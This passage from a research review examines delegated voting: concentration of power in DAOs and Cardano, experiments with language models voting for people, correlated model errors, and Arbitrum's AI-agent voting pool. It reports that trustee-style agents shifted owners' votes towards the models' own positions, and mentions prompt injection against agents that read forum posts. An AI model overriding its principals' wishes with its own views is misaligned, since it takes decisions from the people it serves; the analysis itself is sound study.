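*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) is a broader study, covering over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023. On average, holders delegated about 17 percent of the voting tokens, and many of these delegations went to the same few delegates. Delegates voted on only a third of proposals, although delegation was meant to keep votes from going unused. Fritsch and colleagues report an extreme case in which Uniswap's second-largest delegate had almost 12.8 million delegated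 tokens, all from one address, and had never voted.

Low turnout also makes delegates look more dominant than their holdings would suggest. Hall, in his summary *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, points out that even the most powerful delegates tend to have a fairly small share of the tokens in circulation. Their share of the votes cast is large because most tokens go unused, just as Ada's share of the cooperative's vote was larger when four members' votes were lost. (Hall advises the research team of a16z, the investment firm that published the summary and is itself a major delegate in Compound.)

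Hall and Miyazaki found some signs that people choose delegates sensibly, such as more delegated tokens going to delegates who vote more often. But people who delegate tend to be active voters already, so delegation does less than its supporters hoped to involve people who never vote. Hall and Miyazaki also compared the change in delegation and voting after a DAO opened an online hub for finding delegates with the change over the same period in DAOs that did not open one. They found that the hubs significantly increased both.

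### How much is due to unequal holdings

A delegate can become a super-voter in a DAO with the backing of a single rich holder. Fritsch and colleagues separated delegates who received at least half of their votes from one address from those with broader support. The first group held more than 90 percent of the delegated votes in Compound and Uniswap, but only about 40 percent in ENS. In many of these cases, the holder and the delegate may be the same person using two addresses. Conversely, an investor who spreads tokens over several addresses appears in the data as several delegates, which makes power look more dispersed than it is.

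Using token data from September 2025, Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs. In about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, the ten largest delegates had practically the same share of the votes as the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' share was more than five percentage points larger in a fifth of the DAOs, and the gap reached 19.5 points in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. Delegation therefore adds to concentration in some DAOs, but most of the concentration exists without it.

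*Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, a 2023 study, compares ten DAOs. Power was least concentrated in Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote regardless of holdings. In many of the others, richer holders were also more likely to vote.

Voting power can become concentrated even when nobody delegates. Some DAOs require holders to lock their tokens for up to four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many holders instead give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. According to Pahari and colleagues, the intermediary Convex controls 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, a large exchange, and another intermediary controls 65 percent in Balancer. Holders do this for income, and unlike delegators, they cannot take their votes back.

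### Popular delegates

To find out whether people cluster on popular delegates, it helps to count delegators instead of tokens. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, reconstructed the delegation graphs of five DAOs up to June 2025. The last column below is calculated from their counts:

| DAO | Delegations | To oneself | Most delegators for one delegate | As a share of delegations to others |
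|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 357 | 25% |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 344 | 13% |
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 6,614 | 8% |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 18 | 5% |
| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 454 | 11% |

Except in ENS, most of these delegations are from people who registered to vote for themselves. Such self-delegations can heavily distort a Gini coefficient. In Uniswap, the Gini coefficient for the number of delegators per delegate is 0.08 across all delegates, because nearly all of them have exactly one delegator, usually themselves. It is 0.71 among delegates with more than one delegator.

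In ENS, a single delegate controlled at least half of the delegated votes, but no delegate attracted more than 8 percent of the delegations to others. The difference must come from the size of the holdings behind those delegations. In 2022, Fritsch and colleagues found that it took 18 delegates to form a majority. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens from its own treasury to register for voting, which may explain part of the change since then, but nobody has established this.

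Messias and Ide conclude that delegation amplifies inequality. Their figures support this for Nouns, where the Gini coefficient is 0.75 for token holdings and above 0.94 for voting power. In Compound, ENS and Uniswap, the coefficient for holdings was already above 0.99, so delegation could hardly raise it. In Uniswap, eight or fewer addresses could control half of the tokens, while it took 16 delegates to control half of the delegated votes, so voting power was spread slightly more widely than ownership.

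They also blame the websites where people look for delegates. Tally, a popular one, lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegators or at random, so those who already have many votes can appear first. This could produce the herding that Gölz and colleagues modelled, and Hall recommends against sorting by votes for the same reason. Neither Hall nor Messias and Ide tested whether a different order would change people's choices. A DAO could test this fairly easily by showing some visitors a random order and others a ranking, which would also help measure how strongly popularity attracts delegations.

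### Cardano in 2026

Cardano is a blockchain whose currency, ada, carries votes that holders can delegate to representatives called DReps. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, a community website, listed 847 representatives with delegated votes in late November 2026. About 130 to 145 of them took part in a typical recent decision, and in the median case six cast half of the votes. Representatives held the votes of 14.7 percent of the ada in circulation and used about 70 percent of those votes, so the six cast the votes of about 5 percent of the ada.

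About 65 percent of delegated ada is assigned to a standing option called "always abstain" rather than to a representative. The combined share of this option and a much smaller one, "always no confidence", has risen from 22 percent to about two thirds since records began. Abstention does not give any representative more votes, but on this scale it leaves far fewer votes to outweigh those of the largest representatives.

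Cardano's *DRep Voting Power Concentration*, a problem statement for its developers, cites an analysis in which voting power became more concentrated over time, with a rising Gini coefficient and a falling Nakamoto coefficient, though it was still much less concentrated than in many other DAOs. Large holders can increase or reduce concentration. In January 2026 the Cardano Foundation's chief executive announced that the foundation had delegated another 220 million ada to 11 representatives, about 20 million each, bringing its total delegation to 360 million (Gregaard, 2026, *Cardano Foundation Roadmap*). The foundation did this to distribute power more widely, but its decision alone gave each of the 11 as many votes as thousands of small holders could.

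### What chains can have contributed

| Platform | Can delegates pass votes on? | Votes at the start | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate Party, 2010–2013 | yes | one per member | 38 voters with over 100 delegations |
| Google Votes, 2012–2015 | yes | one per employee | not measured, 3.6% of votes delegated |
| Compound, Uniswap and ENS, 2022 | no | one per token | 8, 11 and 18 delegates held a majority |
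| Cardano, 2026 | not stated | in proportion to ada | 6 representatives cast half of the votes |

The DAOs in the table have some of the most concentrated voting power on record, but transitive delegation cannot be the cause, because their rules don't allow it. They are therefore not evidence that chains create super-voters, or that chains are harmless. In the growth model described earlier, the founder receives most votes through chains, so voting power in a DAO might become even more concentrated if it allowed them.

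The Pirate Party is the only one of these platforms that combined equal votes, chains and a large number of delegations. Its super-voters owed their weight entirely to delegation, but Kling and colleagues do not report how many of those votes were delegated directly and how many came through somebody else. No published record therefore shows how much transitivity itself adds. A researcher could work this out from the database by counting the votes each super-voter would have if every delegation stopped after one step.

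Pahari and colleagues recommend transitive delegation as a way to spread power in DAOs. Exchanges hold more than 10 percent of the tokens on average, mostly for customers who cannot vote with them. Under the proposal, an exchange would divide the votes among these customers, who could then delegate their share. This would bring many unused votes into the count. But if the customers chose the same few well-known delegates, as many token holders do now, power could end up just as concentrated.

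### Whether the decisions were worse

The records are good evidence of who held votes and who used them, but they do not show whether concentration led to worse decisions. Few of the proposals had a right answer that anyone could check later, and no platform held the same vote both with and without delegation.

Kling and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by subtracting all delegated votes from the Pirate Party's results. This left 84.9 percent of the outcomes unchanged. But the calculation treats every delegator as an abstainer, so it compares delegation with low turnout rather than full turnout. It also cannot show whether the delegated votes made the other 15.1 percent of outcomes better or worse.

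Another of their findings shows why this is difficult, because it can be interpreted in two ways. As members gained experience, the share of yes votes among those they cast themselves fell from about 80 percent to below 50 percent. With the votes that delegates cast for them included, the share settled at about 70 percent, because voters with many delegations were more likely to vote yes. Kling and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since hardly any proposal would otherwise have reached two thirds and the party would have stagnated. A critic could reply that the most experienced members wanted to reject these proposals and that the delegates helped to pass them anyway.

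On questions of taste, the 61 percent agreement between delegators and their future delegates suggests that results may not have matched members' preferences well. But people may have delegated mainly on topics where they trusted the delegate's judgement over their own. A platform could measure agreement directly by asking a random sample of delegators, after each vote, how they would have voted, much as Berinsky and colleagues did in their experiments.

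## Tests of language models as delegates

Before anyone delegates a vote to a language model, researchers can compare its ballots with ones people have already cast. This shows how well the model predicts what a person or organisation would choose. Checking whether it chooses well is harder, because few votes have a known right answer.

### Agreement with past DAO votes

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, it received the text, the forum discussion, a score for the discussion's tone, the running vote tally, the results of similar proposals, and market data. Its instructions were to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, to treat the tally as just one piece of evidence, and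 to assume that its vote could change the result.

The agent picked the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 percent for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

The size of the agent's lead over human voters depends on how the average is calculated. On yes-or-no proposals to change something, by far the largest group, human voters agreed with the outcome 94 percent of the time and the agent 99 percent. Weighting the human figures for all types of proposal by the number of proposals gives a human average of about 88 percent, which cuts the agent's lead from 16 points to between four and five. Capponi and colleagues also compared the share of voting power on the agent's side with how often human voters, weighted by their voting power, were on the winning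 side. The medians were 99 percent for the agent and 96 percent for human voters, and the averages were almost equal, at 91.2 and 90.8 percent.

Agreeing with past majorities is weak evidence of good judgement, because most of these votes were one-sided. The winning option had an average of 94 percent of the voting power. A rule that approved every proposed change would be a useful comparison, since it requires no judgement.

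A delegate is most likely to make a difference on contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power. On the 156 proposals of this kind, the agent's agreement with the outcome dropped to 54.2 percent. On contested yes-or-no proposals it was 58 percent, where a coin toss would get 50. On contested proposals, the agent agreed with 67 percent of the voters on average, but they held only 45 percent of the voting power, so it tended to side with many small holders against a few large ones. This lowers the agent's score, but someone who worries about super-voters might count it in the agent's favour.

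The agent's votes matched 91.7 percent of the outcomes even when it voted at the start, without seeing the discussion or any votes, so it was not simply copying the tally. But DAO votes are public, so its training data may have included some of the results.

Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the price of a DAO's token rose after a decision. For yes-or-no proposals to change something, the price rose after 45.9 percent of the agent's choices and 45.7 percent of the DAOs' own. The two figures had to be close because the agent and the DAOs made the same choice 99 percent of the time. Judging which of them chose better would require comparing the cases in which they disagreed, but nobody knows how the price would have moved in those cases if the DAO had made the agent's choice.

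### Voting as a particular person would

A personal agent instead has to cast the vote its owner would have cast. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested this on 10,912 respondents to surveys about the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and chose between the two main candidates. For 2020, both models matched the person's reported vote about 85 percent of the time. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 percentage points, and Llama's by 1.4.

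The errors within some groups were much larger. In the three elections, Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and the share among women 3.3 to 8.6 points too high, making the gender gap look roughly three times its real size. Llama also exaggerated this gap. Repeating the question did not reduce these errors, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents.

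An instruction to represent racial groups fairly made the errors worse. Claude's overestimate of the Democratic share among Native Americans in 2020 grew from 12.4 points to 25.8, though this group had only 89 members. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced Claude's largest error for men or women by 42 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by about 40 percent. It is therefore hard to predict which facts about its owner an agent should use.

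An agent that has worked for someone for years would know more than six facts about them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a step toward such an agent, in which researchers further trained six models on citizens' stated preferences. The resulting "digital twins" predicted people's choices better than a rule that assumed everyone followed their political camp, but were more accurate for some citizens than others.

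### A person's wishes or their interests

An agent could also vote for what it thinks is good for its owner, even if the owner would vote differently. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. Four models voted on behalf of each voter, both on contested policies, such as immigration and universal healthcare, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination.

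In one condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the other, it acted as a trustee and estimated how much a yes or a no would benefit the person in the short and the long term. One version combined the two estimates for each option as

*U* = α *u*(short) + (1 − α) *u*(long),

and voted for the option with the higher total. A low α gives more weight to the long term. Another version used estimates for six five-year periods.

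The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without any voter profile. On contested policies, all four models moved towards their own positions when they put the long term first:

| Model | Votes matching the model's own position when it predicts the person's vote | When it serves the person's long-term interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
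| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The models' own positions were mostly liberal, so the change was greatest for Republican profiles. Their votes matched the model's position 19 percent of the time under prediction and nearly 62 percent under the trustee approach. For Democrats, the rate of agreement fell from 92 to 86 percent. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 percent for people who earned less than $50,000, and from 73 to 78 percent for those who earned more than $100,000.

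On the topics with an expert consensus, the trustee approach mostly brought votes closer to the experts' view. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias on contested policies. But every model's own opinion already matched the experts' on all five topics, so the test cannot show whether a model reasoned well about people's interests or just gave its own opinion. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether either kind of vote was right for them.

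The results still show how much a model's instructions can matter when every agent has just one vote. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, although the voters and their opinions were the same. A company that changed its agents' default instructions in this way could turn a divided electorate into a nearly unanimous one without changing the delegation graph. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general shift towards trustee-like agents could give model providers a great deal of power over decisions.

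### Standing in for people who abstain

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested whether models could represent people who would otherwise not vote. They used the same three US elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents chose local projects to fund. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, filled in ballots based on profiles of real voters.

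The models did well only on simple ballots. In the US elections, which offered two options, they matched individual choices 84.5 percent of the time. In Aarau, where voters could choose from many projects, the match was 5.7 percent on a measure that compares projects in pairs.

When the models cast all the ballots, the projects that won were much closer to the real winners than the individual ballots were to the real ballots. How close they came depended on the voting rule:

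- Utilitarian greedy funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.
- Equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts.
- Phragmén's rule is another way of representing groups of voters in proportion to their size.

The match between the two sets of winners averaged 69.9 percent under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which was 31.6 percent higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes a match easier, but the match was still 22.8 percent higher under the proportional rules when the number of winners was equal.

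Majumdar and colleagues then removed the ballots of residents who seemed likely to abstain because they had little interest in politics, poor digital skills or little trust in institutions. This changed which projects won, and the researchers measured how much of the lost agreement with the original result the models' ballots could restore. In one case, models voted on behalf of 94 of 126 residents with little interest in politics. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50 percent more of the lost agreement than when models voted on behalf of people chosen at random. The advantage was 40 percent for residents with poor digital skills and 25 percent for those with little trust. Averaged over the three groups, the proportional rules recovered 7.5 percent more than utilitarian greedy.

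The researchers conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to errors by AI. They are, partly because the outcome under equal shares does not depend much on who votes. Cheap projects need few supporters, and 84 percent of the winners in Aarau would have stayed the same if 80 percent of the voters had abstained and nobody had replaced them. A result that changes little when most ballots are removed can also change little when many are inaccurate, so this resilience is weak evidence that the models accurately predicted what the absent residents wanted.

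Qi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Aarau study, later pointed out that combining ballots removes random errors but not errors that a model makes consistently about a whole group. Majumdar and colleagues do not recommend replacing voters with AI, and they exclude people who abstain on purpose.

### How often models make the same mistakes

By the jury theorem, a majority vote can correct many of the agents' mistakes if everyone's agent makes different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models err independently by comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same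 company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

This measure only covers questions that both models got wrong. In a yes-or-no vote, two wrong answers are always the same, so what matters is how often models are wrong about the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* voters with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would vary as much is

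*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, although Kohli calculated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

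Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on such questions. The comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human judges had chosen, so a majority of those judges could never be wrong.

Majority votes among models were often less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models. When the models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

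| Task | Models | Majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Shared errors also affect numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and 30 answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

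If agents all use the same model, their errors can be almost identical. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. When they ran the same model several times, the correlation between its errors was typically close to 1, and taking the majority of three runs helped very little. Between open models from different families, it was about 0.6. (This correlation describes an underlying tendency to err rather than the errors themselves, so the figure is not directly comparable with Kohli's.)

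Li and Hai also derived a limit on what a majority can achieve. If each agent is right with probability *p* and the underlying correlation is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large group is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, this is about 14 percent. Even a million agents would therefore be right only 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one.

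*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general condition for such a limit. A large group keeps failing if, in some situations, each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If what the agents share makes them less reliable but always leaves them right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group still finds the right answer. A misleading fact in every model's training data is therefore much more dangerous than a question that is simply hard.

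Personal agents may have less in common than the models in these tests, which all received the same instructions. But different instructions do not necessarily improve group decisions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of a model different strategies for solving competition math problems, and this did not improve their majority vote.

### An illustration with nine agents

Suppose nine members of the housing cooperative each have a personal agent, and the question is whether a new boiler would pay for itself. Each agent is right 80 percent of the time. The numbers below are an illustration rather than measurements:

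| How the agents err | Accuracy of the majority | Largest share of the votes | Effective number of delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98% | 11% | 9 |
| All together half of the time, otherwise independently | 89% | 11% | 9 |
| Always together | 80% | 11% | 9 |

The 89 percent is the average of 98 and 80. Li and Hai's formula for groups of limited size gives about 85 percent for nine agents at a correlation of 0.6.

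The last two columns never change, although in the last row the nine agents decide exactly as a single delegate with nine votes would.

### When a shared model is still more accurate

If a group's agents always make the same errors, the group is as accurate as the model they use. Delegation can still improve the group's decisions, but only if the model is right more often than the majority of users would be if they voted themselves, not just more often than the average user.

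How demanding this condition is depends on the size of the group. Suppose again that the model is right 80 percent of the time, and that people err independently. The table shows how accurate each person has to be for the group to do equally well without the model:

| People in the group | Accuracy each person needs |
|---|---|
| 9 | 63% |
| 101 | 54% |
| 1,001 | 51% |

A good model can make a small committee much more accurate, but it may make a large, moderately informed electorate less accurate. In Mooers and colleagues' dot task, people who were individually right less than 60 percent of the time formed groups of 125 that were right at least 90 percent of the time. A shared model that was right 80 percent of the time would have made those groups less accurate.

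The condition is easier to meet if people's errors also have common causes. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98 percent of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions, and that answer is right 60 percent of the time, the majority's overall accuracy falls to 79 percent, just below the model's. If most people are wrong about a question, even a mediocre model would help.

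In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point about companies that all use the same algorithm to choose employees. They agree that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information than a single algorithm that is only about as good as each of them, but a much better single algorithm could make up for the loss of variety. They add that a single system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether this is feasible.

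The comparisons between majorities and single models also show that, on these tasks, people would usually have done at least as well if everyone had used the best model as if each had used a different one. But the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the right answers. In politics, people often have to choose a model without knowing how reliable it is on the question before them.

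*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with users of the forecasting website Metaculus on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The users' combined forecast had about half the average squared error of the best model. These models are no longer current, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, so the result may not hold for newer models or ordinary voters.

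Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had a view on any question.

Human judgement may also become less independent if voters ask the same models for advice. Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT launched. But the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule out such a shift.

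Even a model with excellent taste has no right to overrule a building's residents on matters of taste, such as the colour of the stairwell.

### One model behind many votes

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen a personal agent that votes on all legislation according to its owner's views. Nobody would hold more than one vote, but if most of the agents ran on one company's model, the company could influence most of the votes, by accident or on purpose.

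Adding up the votes by model as well as by delegate can make this visible. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 agents use the same model and four other models are used by 100 agents each. The effective number of delegates is 1,000, but the effective number of models is 2.5, and the most common model has 60 percent of the votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of AI models that answer questions about images. A large family of nearly identical models contributes about one independent opinion, but an ordinary majority vote counts every member in full.

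Counting by model gives only a rough estimate of who has power. It overstates concentration when agents faithfully represent owners who disagree, since two copies of a model can then vote on opposite sides, and understates it when different models make the same mistakes. Agents that run on the same model are therefore most likely to act as a super-voter on technical questions where owners have no firm opinion, or when the agents' instructions let them put their own judgement first.

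This kind of concentration is also harder to escape than ordinary concentration. If Ben loses confidence in Ada, he can take his vote back and choose someone who thinks differently, but if he switches from his agent to a competitor's model, it may well make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven companies was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes.

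Lavi considers power the most serious problem with the proposal, because whoever sets up the system would then have to give up control of it. Lavi sees some hope in open-source models, which people can run without depending on a large company. That would make it harder for a company to change everybody's agent at once. But if most people downloaded the same model, their agents would still make the same mistakes.

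## AI delegates that have held real voting power

The DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, delegated 7,000,000 votes to a pool for small token holders. AI agents took over the voting in that pool, and the DAO then took back almost all of the votes.

### A voter pool for small holders

Few holders of Arbitrum's ARB tokens vote. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) argues that not voting is rational for someone with $500 worth of tokens, whose vote is "a drop in the bucket". Event Horizon, a team that runs voting pools in several DAOs, asked Arbitrum to delegate 7,000,000 ARB from its treasury to a pool that anyone could join for free after an identity check. Members would vote among themselves, and the pool would cast all 7,000,000 votes for the winning option.

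Event Horizon called this "implicit delegation", because members who did not vote left their share of the pool to those who did. If 100 people voted, each would direct 70,000 ARB on average, and if fewer voted, each would direct more. This was meant to attract voters, but it also made the pool easy to capture when turnout was low. Event Horizon later reported that an average of only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months, so six to eight people were enough to direct 7,000,000 votes.

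In April 2024, Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool*, an earlier version of the proposal, won 99.7 percent of the votes on Snapshot, a website where DAOs hold votes outside the blockchain. Some delegates had second thoughts before the final vote. In the forum thread *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, one wrote that delegates should get their votes from individuals and not from a treasury, and another feared "an artificial power imbalance". Event Horizon replied that one wallet representing 1,000 voices was more decentralised than ten wallets representing one person each, but fewer than 1,000 people voted.

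The DAO approved the delegation, which began in September 2024 and was to last a year. The pool did not include members' own tokens. Its voting weight came from a single decision by the DAO, so the case cannot show how a super-voter emerges from many individual delegations. It does show that voting power can pass through several parties and end up with an AI agent.

### From members to agents

By the spring of 2025, Event Horizon had concluded that people "want to be heard, yet they don't want to 'do governance'". It gave each member an AI agent. The member spends less than two minutes answering a few questions about their preferences, and the agent then votes on every proposal until the member tells it otherwise. The agents also read the forum discussions and write a reason for each vote. Members created more than 150 agents in about two weeks.

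Security was another reason for the change. Somebody had recently joined the pool under several identities (a Sybil attack). Event Horizon responded by routing all votes through agents, because it could freeze agents that looked suspicious. It could also read members' conversations with their agents for signs that one person was using several identities. Event Horizon acknowledged that this made the pool more centralised, but argued that access to it was "a free privilege and not a right".

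By then, the votes depended on five parties:

| Party | Role | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | owned the tokens | could take them back through a Snapshot vote |
| The MSS, a group that manages shared wallets for the DAO | held the tokens and delegated their votes to the pool | could make the pool abstain |
| Event Horizon | ran the pool and the agents | could freeze agents |
| The member | gave an agent its preferences | could tell the agent how to vote |
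| The agent | cast one vote within the pool | none over the others |

Most of this supervision works only if somebody is paying attention. Members could preview their agent's vote and change it, but the system was designed for people who did not want to follow every proposal. Event Horizon assumed that members who kept their agents running were satisfied with them, but members who had forgotten about their agents would also have left them running.

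Event Horizon also asked whether a DAO would rather have ten people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure was hypothetical, and adding agents does not cancel out the errors they share. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a later plan for Arbitrum, describes the lack of differentiation between agents as one of the approach's greatest limitations. Different instructions changed the agents' reasoning only subtly, and the team believed it would have to train the models further to get larger differences.

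A Sybil attack, which relies on fake members, is harder when there are more agents, because the attacker needs 101 of 200 votes instead of eight of 15. But an attacker who can manipulate the underlying model needs no fake members. Participants in the discussion of *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Agents that read forum posts before voting are an obvious target.

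### How much power the pool had

The pool cast all 7,000,000 votes for whichever side won its internal vote, however narrowly. When 79 of 96 votes in the pool favoured a grant programme, for example, the 17 opponents had no effect on how the pool voted in the DAO. Event Horizon's *Roadmap* lists future plans for proportional voting, in which a 60–40 split among the agents would split the tokens 60–40.

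Event Horizon's mid-term report misleadingly says that each of its voters represented about 43,000 ARB and ranked around 65th among all voters. The average is correct for about 160 voters, but Event Horizon cast all 7,000,000 votes in the DAO as a single voter. Members who were outvoted within Event Horizon had their share of those votes cast against their wishes.

The published reasons do not always explain the pool's votes either. In one of the last votes before the agents took over, the pool opposed a plan to diversify the treasury, according to Event Horizon. Its summary of nine voters' reasons mentions arguments in favour nine times and arguments against only twice. Other members may have voted without giving a reason, but an outsider could not have learned from the summary why the pool voted no.

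Whether 7,000,000 votes could change a decision depended on turnout and on how divided the other voters were. According to Event Horizon's *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, a copy of a DAO proposal from early 2026, the quorum (minimum turnout) for ordinary decisions was then about 145.6 million ARB. At that turnout, the pool would have had just under 5 percent of the votes, enough to decide any yes-or-no vote in which the others split more evenly than 52.5 to 47.5.

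Event Horizon's original claim that the pool was too small to flip a typical proposal was reasonable, since most DAO votes are too one-sided for the pool to change the result, but it could still decide close votes. After the Sybil attack, Event Horizon offered to make the pool abstain from contentious votes that it was likely to decide. The pool's 7,000,000 votes would still have helped the DAO reach quorum, because Arbitrum counts abstentions towards it. But small holders would have lost their influence on the votes where it could have changed the result.

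### The vote to cut the delegation

In May 2025, L2BEAT, a research group and one of Arbitrum's delegates, asked the DAO to reconsider the delegation of treasury tokens to the Arbitrum Community Pool. Its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* notes that the pool was by then the 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of those tokens. L2BEAT thought voting by agents was worth trying, but the DAO had never approved it, and the original plan to involve many small holders had not worked. The proposal offered three options: leave the delegation at 7,000,000 ARB, cut it to 100,000, or end it.

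The main argument for keeping the delegation was about quorum rather than AI. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum for constitutional changes and was about to lower it from 5 to 4.5 percent of the votable tokens. One delegate calculated that removing 7,000,000 reliable votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of the lower quorum. He was slightly sceptical of AI voting but still favoured keeping the delegation. Others wanted a smaller cut that left 500,000 or 1,000,000 ARB, but this option was not on the ballot.

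Supporters of the cut said that 100,000 ARB was enough to continue the experiment but too little to swing a vote. Several also doubted that the pool had brought in many new people. In the forum discussion of *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the delegate group SEEDGov noted that 187 agents were now active, though barely 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled them all. Entropy, another organisation active in the DAO, found low participation and weak protection against Sybil attacks, but abstained because it wanted to delay the cut by a week to avoid endangering the vote on the quorum.

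Those who wanted to end the delegation argued that a project that changes its purpose should apply again. One warned that if a project with 7,000,000 ARB could change its purpose without a vote, others would do the same. Some objected on principle to AI voting with any number of tokens. FranklinDAO also voted to end the delegation, but proposed dividing the votes among delegates who had taken part in more than about 75 percent of recent decisions, with at most 500,000 ARB each. This would have kept the votes active without giving them all to one pool.

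Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal, and so did its pool, with 189 votes for the cut, 25 for keeping the delegation, three for ending it and one abstention. Under the pool's own rule, 7,000,000 votes therefore went to a proposal that would remove 6,900,000 of them. The agents read the forum, where Event Horizon had already endorsed the proposal, so the result is weak evidence that they were indifferent to power or unusually public-spirited.

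The cut received the most votes across the DAO. According to an update in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, turnout exceeded 3 percent of the votable tokens, and the MSS then started returning 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury.

The debate is good evidence of how a group reacts when an AI delegate appears with a large block of votes. Many delegates were curious about the agents and willing to let them continue with little power. They objected mainly to the lack of approval, the poor turnout and the size of the block. The result is harder to read as a measure of trust in AI, because voters could choose only between 7,000,000, 100,000 and nothing, and some were thinking about the quorum.

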